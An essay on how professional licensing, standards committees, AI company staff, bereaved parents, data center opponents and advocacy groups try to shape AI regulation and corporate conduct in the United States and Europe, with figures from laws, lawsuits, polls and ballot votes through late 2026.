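In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first states to restrict AI in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed people to offer therapy to the public. They can use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and drafting treatment plans, which they must review and approve. They cannot let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make its own treatment decisions or detect emotions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The legislature passed the bill unanimously, according to OPEN MINDS's *Eyes on AI*.

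The stated purpose of Illinois's act prohibiting AI therapy is to protect consumers. But *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes a description of the law as "also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers."

A rule can do both. One way to judge the balance is to imagine a chatbot as good as a therapist. Unlike the 1938 drug law, the Illinois Act gives a company no way to sell its product by showing that it is safe, so the Act would protect therapists even from a competitor that harms nobody. This is a drawback for the many people who cannot find or afford a therapist. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, people with depression who used a purpose-built chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list, although the researchers monitored the conversations for signs of danger, which an ordinary app might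 not do.

The Act may also protect the public less than it seems to. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings. Someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about suicidal thoughts in the middle of the night is probably outside the law. (The drafting is odd in another way. The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, presumably to spare psychiatrists the limits on AI, but read literally this would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all.)

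Oregon's nurses got a much narrower rule. They became anxious after a technology company announced a $9-an-hour AI program that could do work that nurses are paid ten times as much to do, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025). Travis Nelson, a nurse and state representative, introduced a bill to stop AI from using nursing titles. Nelson's reason, given in the handout *Nurse Title Protections*, is that patients might be confused about who is caring for them.

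PYMNTS's *Labor Unions Push States to Rein in Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2025) credits the Oregon Nurses Association with championing the law. The amended text of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) reserves eight specific titles for humans, such as "registered nurse" and "nurse practitioner". It apparently does not reserve the word "nurse" alone, although PYMNTS reports that it does. The bill first presented to the Oregon Legislative Assembly (2025) included that word, but the Senate removed it. The House accepted the changes and the governor signed the bill in June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2748* (2025). A company can probably still sell an "AI nurse" in Oregon as far as this law is concerned.

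The law also doesn't limit what the software does. A patient is less likely to mistake a program for a registered nurse, but the $9-an-hour program could do all the same work under another name. The law is therefore a weak protection for nurses' jobs, and companies had little reason to oppose it.

### Doctors and lawyers

The American Medical Association and the American Bar Association have mostly set terms for using AI instead of trying to keep it out of their professions. The medical association's 2023 principles call for human review when insurers use AI to deny care. They also say that a hospital or insurer that forces doctors to use an AI system should be liable for harm the doctors could not prevent. This would save doctors money, but it would also make the organization that chose the system pay for the harm.

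Under the lawyers' 2024 guidance, lawyers remain responsible for work AI helps them produce and may bill only for the hours they actually spend. The billing rule suggests that the profession wasn't acting purely out of self-interest, because a lawyer who charges by the hour loses eight hours of fees if AI cuts a ten-hour job to two.

Lawyers also have to sign what they file in federal court. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Having to sign gives people a personal reason to check the AI's work, but they also need time to do it. In an eight-hour day, a doctor can spend 24 minutes on each AI-drafted report if there are 20 to approve, but less than two and a half minutes if there are 200.

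### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Unlike licensing rules, which govern how professionals use AI, technical standards can affect the design of the product. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose employees or run critical infrastructure, to manage risks, use suitable data and be accurate. It does not specify how accurate they must be. Companies can follow a "harmonised standard" instead of working this out for themselves, and the law then presumes that they comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organizations, to write standards on ten subjects.

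The two organizations do not publish the names of the people on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked for them online, largely on LinkedIn, and found 143. According to its report *Bias baked in* (2025), 54 of them worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four people each.

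The committee has more than 300 experts, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so the members identified may not be typical. Consultants probably advertise their committee work more than civil servants do. But even if nobody else on a committee of 300 worked for a company or consultancy, those 78 people would still make up about a quarter of it. The Commission accepts that industry has a majority, but argues that technical standards need industry's knowledge and that civil society has more experts on this committee than it had for other safety laws.

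A large company can also join the national delegation of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the process, said that drafting often starts from a blank page, so a company with an internal policy can offer it as the first draft.

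Industry was well represented on the boiler committee too. But engineers can agree more easily on how much pressure a seam must withstand than on how much bias a hiring system may have, which is a political question. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation asked, "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?" Shrishak pointed out that a company could carry out every required step for detecting bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

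There are some checks on the committee. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before giving it legal effect. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Dates in a document from the European Ombudsman suggest that the complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a small watchdog. The complaint made the secrecy an official issue, but the Ombudswoman cannot compel the Commission to act.

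### Why the standards ran late

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, but in April Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026. In *What happened*, Smith blames the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, a tight timetable, and requirements in the Act that no existing international work covered. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and it had to reach a consensus. It had little more than two years to cover ten subjects, while the boiler engineers took about four years to write one code.

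Critics of the process want more outsiders on the committee, but a larger committee may take longer to agree. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked in October 2025 for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards by the end of 2026. That probably favored organizations that could already afford to take part.

The first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, gained legal effect in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. By then the EU had amended the Act, which will now take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had cited the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. When a law depends on a private committee, the committee's delays can postpone the law,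 and the companies that would have had to comply lose little. There is no good evidence, however, that companies slowed the work on purpose.

### Letters, resignations and gag clauses

Without licenses, AI researchers have relied on publicity, persuasion and threats to quit.

| Date | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 4,000 Google staff opposed a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025 |
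| March 2023 | Researchers and others asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months | No leading company paused |
| November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI staff threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive | Altman was back within five days |
| May 2024 | Former OpenAI staff objected to exit agreements that barred criticism | OpenAI released them from those terms |
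| April 2026 | More than 600 Google staff asked their chief executive to refuse a Pentagon deal | Google signed the deal |
| October 2026 | A Google DeepMind engineer resigned and publicly criticized the company | Google said it would not enforce its gag clause against former staff |

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff were willing to leave the company, which showed how much leverage AI researchers can have. But they used it to get their chief executive back, and many of them owned shares that would have lost value if the company had fallen apart. At Google, the 600 people who signed the 2026 petition were well under 1% of the workforce. Like the unions, Google's staff were easier to organize over jobs. A petition for layoff protections that July had 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

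The engineer who resigned, Sofia Liguori, had worked on using AI to save electricity. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she tried to get colleagues to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel, then decided to leave when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) emphasizes that she was objecting to existing military contracts, not to a possible AI catastrophe.

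Her resignation did not end either contract, but it drew attention to a clause that banned DeepMind researchers for life from criticizing the company. Staff said the clause could also silence warnings about AI risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Within weeks Google made a much smaller concession than giving up a contract, saying that it would ease the terms for new employees and would not enforce the clause against people who criticized the company after leaving.

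British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to health. But a researcher with doubts about an unreleased model may not know whether reporting them would be protected, and may not want to risk a lawsuit. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Such laws make it safer to speak up, but they do not give employees the power to stop what they report, which the mine safety committees had.

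### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London are seeking a collective agreement that would let them refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on certain projects, such as technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. This is similar to an engineer's right not to stamp a plan.

On November 12, 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a union ballot at Google DeepMind. The bargaining unit would cover about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a *WIRED* report. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number at 1,200 and treats the vote as imminent. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and respected employees' right to decide.

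Winning the vote might not get the staff the right to refuse. DeepMind argues that the law limits what it has to negotiate over, and on this point it seems to be right. When a British union wins recognition through the committee, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays but can decline to discuss anything else. The staff would need to use their leverage to get ethics onto the agenda.

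AI company staff do have some bargaining power. Steinhorn, whose publisher campaigns for workers, reports that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing researchers it cannot easily replace. A recent change in the law also helps unions reach staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the union Prospect can now recruit inside Google's British offices.

### The statement on Anthropic

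On November 18, 2026, the day before shares in the AI developer Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center was referring partly to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

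The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, AI safety researchers, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories had founded AI companies. Like the distillers and temperance campaigners of 1906, they could support the same text for different reasons.

The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but it did not stop the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). There is no sign yet that Anthropic changed a policy because of it. Anthropic has long argued that it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The statement asked people to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power, but did not name a rule, a vote or a boycott. This probably made it easier for people who disagree about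 AI policy to sign, but it also gave Anthropic nothing specific to agree to.

The center's one-sentence statement of 2023 may have achieved more. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Britain announced an international AI safety summit about a week later, but the summit was probably already in preparation, so the statement likely had little to do with it. Still, scientists' signatures are probably most useful for persuading officials that a danger is real, and put less pressure on a company that has already heard the argument and decided to carry on.

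### What happens when expertise gets cheaper

A profession needs new members, and there are signs that AI is already reducing junior hiring. Suppose 1,000 people join a profession each year, work for 40 years, and become experts after ten. The profession has 40,000 members, including 30,000 experts. If the intake halves, the number of experts does not change for ten years, because the people who will become experts in that time have already joined. After that, the number falls by 500 a year. An employer or regulator could cut junior hiring for a decade before noticing a shortage of people able to judge whether a system is safe.

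In the meantime, AI could make expert work much cheaper for people outside the companies. If a technical comment on a draft standard costs $20,000 in expert time, a company with $2 million can afford 100 comments and a charity with $40,000 can afford two. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the company can afford 4,000 and the charity 80. The company can still afford 50 times as many, but the charity can now comment on every clause of a 60-clause draft.

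This would only partly help groups like those on the European committee. AI cannot give a charity more votes in a national delegation, and committee members would have to read the extra comments. Regulators who cannot match AI companies' salaries could use AI to examine safety reports, but they might have to rent the AI from a company they regulate. Outsiders with general expertise would not know what happened in a company's private tests, so people inside the company would still matter.

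There may be fewer of them, however. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. People still decide what to build and check the results, so this does not mean that Anthropic could manage without 90% of its engineers. For now, the people doing this work may even have more leverage. Liguori told Steinhorn that models need continuous maintenance, so AI companies "cannot afford strikes". That argument is less convincing if AI agents can do more of the maintenance. DeepMind's organizers seem to have anticipated this, and told Steinhorn that researchers should unionize now, before companies claim that automation can replace them too.

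Licensed professions may keep their power longer than engineers at AI companies, whose employers can replace them with AI without anyone's permission. In Illinois, for example, an AI system cannot legally practice as a therapist, even if it matches one in skill. Changing that would require a legislative vote, though cheap competition from AI would give legislators a reason to change it.

Smaller teams would also mean fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose a dangerous project needs 200 engineers and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 engineers and AI agents doing the rest of the work, the chance falls to about 18%. The true figures would differ because real colleagues influence each other.

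## Parents, consumer groups and residents near data centers

An AI company may be able to replace many of its engineers, but it still needs customers, land and electricity, and people can still sue it. This gives some leverage to two groups that formed because of AI: parents whose children were harmed after using chatbots, and residents who don't want a data center nearby. Automation does not directly weaken either group, because their leverage doesn't come from their jobs.

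### The chatbot lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

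Both sides could give such exact figures because chatbots leave transcripts, whereas the families of people killed by boilers or cars usually needed experts to work out what had happened. But a transcript does not prove that the chatbot caused the death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, and some of them would have died whatever the chatbot said. The families have to show that the product's design made things worse.

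In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

A company might settle one case to limit its losses in later ones. Suppose a family has a 25% chance of winning $20 million, so its claim is worth $5 million on average. Another 200 families could bring similar claims, and a win for the first family would raise each one's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Losing the first case would cost the company $20 million plus an expected $400 million in later cases. A cautious company might pay much more than $5 million to avoid that risk, although winning at trial would discourage some of the other families.

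Lawsuits have other advantages for a small group. As in the car cases, the lawyers usually work for a share of the award. They can also demand internal documents that the company would not show a legislator. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which was already suing social media companies, filed several of the chatbot cases, so the parents did not have to build their own organization.

But a settlement removes much of this leverage. The family gets compensation and the company avoids a precedent, but the other 200 families get no ruling they can rely on. The internal documents may also stay secret. A settlement can therefore be best for the parents in one case and still protect the public less than a trial would have.

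The companies did change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits were probably one reason, but the companies also faced other pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate.

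### California's law and the stricter bill

California passed one of the first laws on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Because parents can enforce the law themselves this way, it depends less on officials than the mine and food laws did. But Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and apps for parents, withdrew its support because late amendments had weakened the bill.

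The group preferred AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed the same day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom objected that the bill could amount to banning minors from using such products. He had a point, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never say something harmful. Supporters could reply that a product that cannot meet the bill's standard should not be sold to children. The 1938 drug law treated new medicines in roughly this way, although it required evidence of safety rather than a guarantee.

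Common Sense Media responded to the veto by proposing a ballot measure. OpenAI filed a competing one, and in January 2026 the two agreed on a joint measure that included age checks, parental controls and independent audits. As with Mactaggart's privacy measure, the threat of a public vote led a company to negotiate. The compromise gave OpenAI a say in the rules, and some other child-safety advocates thought Common Sense Media had conceded too much. Common Sense Media had been working with OpenAI on guidelines for teenagers since 2024, which raises much the same question about independence as the teachers' union's partnerships.

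Parents have been unusually successful for such a small group. Politicians in both parties want to be seen protecting children, and a grieving parent is hard to dismiss as a special interest. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave child-safety laws in place. The exception protects what parents have won but does not cover rules about dangerous uses of AI by adults.

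### What residents can withhold

A data center needs a site, permits and a lot of electricity, and local people have some influence over each. A part-time county board can delay a project with one vote. A hypothetical data center with expected sales of $10 billion a year would lose more than $800 million in sales for each month it opened late.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion in American data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that total was for delayed projects, some of which might have been late anyway. State legislators also considered more than 200 bills on data centers in 2025, and over 40 became law, according to an article on Mondaq.

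Companies can often look for another site, but this gets harder as opposition spreads. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports a poll in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. The votes in November 2026 were a better test of opposition, because answering a poll takes little effort.

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers in various ways, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the data centers lost all but one. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where people are already angry, so these towns were not typical. But the opponents won nearly every vote, which suggests that they were more than a noisy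 minority.

The issue also came up in statewide races. In Texas, the Democrats elected governor and senator had both campaigned on data centers. Ruddock (2026) writes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Many other things affect a statewide election, so these results are weaker evidence of voters' views on data centers than the local votes are.

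Much of the organizing began before data centers were national news. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. Like the unions and women's clubs, they already had members and experience by the time the issue became popular.

### The permitting Act

On September 30, 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators released the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill of nearly 500 pages to speed up federal permits for energy and other infrastructure. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, just over two weeks after the elections, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to NACo's *U.S. Congress passes comprehensive permitting reform bill with key county wins* (2026). Trump signed it on December 3, according to Geman's *President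 Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026). The outgoing Congress passed the law, so the members elected in November had no vote on it.

The Act takes several kinds of leverage away from local opponents:

- **Time to sue.** People used to have five years to challenge energy projects in court, and now have 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Someone who learns of a project six months after its approval will be too late.
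- **Grounds to sue.** IFP's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from a think tank that favors faster construction, says the bill clarifies the scope of federal environmental reviews and limits litigation over them. It also limits court review of decisions on water and historic preservation.
- **Power lines.** A high-voltage line previously needed approval from every state it crossed. The Act creates a federal framework for permits and cost-sharing, according to Lala (2026), in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*. A state or town will find it harder to stop a data center by blocking its electricity.

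Tribes may also lose influence. Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted against the bill because it ignored tribes' views on changes to the National Historic Preservation Act.

AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) goes further and argues that the permitting bill "preempts the few levers" local, state and Tribal authorities have over big technology companies. This is fair about lawsuits and power lines but seems overstated about land. The National Association of Counties had been lobbying to preserve counties' power over where data centers go, according to its *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*, and it joined a letter urging Congress to pass the permitting bill. Counties would be unlikely to support a bill that took away their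 zoning powers. They also build roads and other projects that need federal permits, so they had their own reasons to want faster reviews.

In return, the bill protects residents by requiring federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), a climate group's case for the bill, adds that households will not have to cover the cost if a data center closes or never opens. Communities can also get federal technical help to evaluate proposals. This might help a town with one part-time planner, though the decision will still be hard if the neighboring town is eager to approve the project.

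Although the new payments are large for households, they are small for the AI industry. Edwards reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. The extra $35 billion averages $3.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of the more than $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure.

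This may explain why companies were willing to pay. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had already signed a voluntary White House pledge in March 2026 to cover their power and grid costs, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). In September the House passed a bill on the same subject by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Legislators find it much easier to agree on who should pay for data centers than on whether companies should build them.

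The industry had already suffered a setback over an earlier bill, which would have cut the time to challenge a data center's permits to 90 days and limited which courts could hear the cases. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes how the environmental law group learned of the bill two days before a committee was due to consider it and produced a joint letter within hours. The House Judiciary Committee delayed its vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026). Thomas Massie, a Republican on the committee, said he opposed the bill "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law" (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation).

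The later bill was harder to defeat because it helped many industries, divided the environmental movement, and was not mainly about data centers. Heatmap describes a partial split between newer climate groups such as Evergreen Action, which wanted power lines for wind and solar, and older ones such as Earthjustice. According to a leaked transcript, Heatmap reports, opponents planned to link the bill to data centers within hours of its release, presumably because data centers were so unpopular. Heatmap concludes that the bill was not purely good for the data center industry but was still harmful to the cause of the industry's critics.

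### Does opposition to data centers lead to AI safety rules?

Many people support AI safety rules and also oppose data centers near them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In another poll, 71% opposed a nearby data center. If the two polls are comparable, at least 51% hold both views (71 + 80 − 100), though they don't necessarily campaign for both.

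The two causes share opponents. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws as part of a budget bill. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the moratorium would also have prevented local limits on data centers. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The NCSL, which represents state legislatures, credits its "intense lobbying campaign", but many other groups also lobbied. AI Now has since added a chapter on defending state AI laws to its guide for data center campaigners (AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*), so at least some organizers are trying to connect the issues.

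Some politicians also connect them. Josh Hawley, one of two Republican senators to vote against the permitting bill, has co-sponsored bills to keep companion chatbots away from minors and to test advanced AI systems for dangers. Bernie Sanders, who with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed a national moratorium on data centers, also warns that people could lose control of AI. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that worked closely with the two on the moratorium, dismissed a bill about electricity costs as inadequate, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

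Most of the evidence from voters points the other way. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that their main concerns in November were energy bills, land use and local control. A company can address these concerns without changing its AI, for example by paying for a power line, moving to another county or installing quieter cooling equipment. Residents whose electricity bills stop rising may lose interest in the issue.

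Local power over data centers is also hard to use for AI safety. A county can use zoning to regulate noise, water and buildings, but generally not what a trained AI model can do. It could perhaps ask a developer for safety commitments in exchange for a permit, but it would have trouble checking them, and the developer might go elsewhere. The Trump order of December 2025 also treats the issues separately, exempting state laws on data center infrastructure from its proposed preemption but not state laws on AI model safety.

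Opposition to data centers could still affect AI safety by making computing power scarcer. If enough places refuse them, companies will train new models more slowly, even if voters didn't intend this. The building trades would fight a slowdown, and some of the computing would move abroad. But residents may help people who want a pause more by delaying construction than by joining a campaign about AI models.

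So far, data center opponents seem to care more about local control and lower bills than about AI safety. The best opportunity for a broader alliance with AI safety advocates is a federal proposal that threatens both groups' goals, as the 2025 moratorium did.

### Cheaper campaigning

AI should especially help small groups, because they cannot afford lawyers and researchers. A residents' group with only 150 days to sue may have to read thousands of pages of permits quickly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomized trial of AI tools by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, found that law students using a reasoning model were between 34% and 140% more productive on most of the legal tasks tested, although that model also invented some material. With a 100% gain, a group that can afford 50 hours of legal work would get 100 hours' worth done.

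Unlike most residents, the students were trained to spot errors. The models have also improved a great deal since then, so both the gains and the error rates are probably out of date. The company seeking a permit can use the same tools, but a group that previously could not file a competent objection probably gains more than a company that already had a team of lawyers, because the first such objection matters more than the hundredth.

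Emails written by AI can also get replies from legislators. In a 2020 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model that is primitive by today's standards, wrote the rest. Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. Language models could therefore help volunteers who write badly, but they could also help a company send emails from a thousand volunteers who don't exist.

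### Machine-written comments

American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. The 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, drew more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal, and one college student submitted 7.7 million opposing it.

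Those comments were often easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether a language model could avoid this. Weiss submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a Medicaid proposal in Idaho, more than half of all the comments received, and then told the officials so that they could discard them. When Weiss asked people to sort the machine-written comments from human ones, they did no better than chance.

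A flood of fake comments can hide real ones. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a rule and officials have time to read 2,000 comments, so they can read them all. If someone adds 19,000 plausible fakes and officials read a random 2,000 of the total, they will see only about 100 of the real ones.

Something like this may have happened in Southern California. In 2025 the regional air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing its plan to phase down gas-powered heaters, and its board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that opponents had used an AI-assisted campaign platform, and that some people whose names were on the comments told the agency they had not written them. It's impossible to say whether the comments changed the result, since businesses and local officials also opposed the plan, but they would have needed to change only two members'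 votes.

The damage is limited because agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count them, and they can use AI to group similar ones. A larger danger may be that officials stop trusting comments and emails altogether, which would hurt unorganized people most. A union can show that it has paying members, and a room full of residents at a county meeting is hard to fake. Ballot measures are even safer because officials check who is voting.

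### Fewer readers for the press

AI also affects the newspapers and broadcasters that small groups rely on for attention. The *New York Times* brought both the Setzer and Raine cases to a national audience. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. This reporting is expensive, and readers' visits help pay for it.

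Search engines that answer questions with AI give people less reason to visit websites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. The study was observational, and Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need only a short answer, so the true effect could be smaller. But Google search traffic to publishers also fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to the analytics company Chartbeat.

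The closure of a local newspaper can make companies behave worse. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, a 2022 study by the accounting scholars Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, compared company facilities in places where a local paper closed with facilities elsewhere. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, which suggests that the violations became more serious. These figures cannot be applied directly to AI, because lower search traffic does not always close a newspaper. Local reporters are also the people most likely to notice when a shell company buys 500 acres for a data center.

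AI can also make reporting cheaper, for example by searching thousands of planning documents for the names of shell companies. Some publishers now earn money by licensing their articles to AI developers, while others, including the *New York Times*, are suing them. Licensing could help replace lost advertising revenue, but it would make newspapers depend on companies they ought to investigate, as many depended on patent medicine makers before 1906.

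## Frontier AI laws and the money behind them

Anthropic is a major donor to the main political network supporting stricter rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and those rules would apply to Anthropic's own models. They are meant to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers and small advocacy groups started the campaign for these rules, and their first big fight was in California.

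### California tries twice

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit.

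The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union, the National Organization for Women and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. These backers gave the bill expertise and publicity, but few of them could do political damage to a governor who vetoed it.

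OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did some well-known computer scientists, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Many of them feared that developers would stop releasing models for others to modify if developers could be held responsible for what others did with those models.

Anthropic first asked for changes, especially to the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had happened. Wiener narrowed that power and dropped a proposed new regulator. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, calls this tentative support. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

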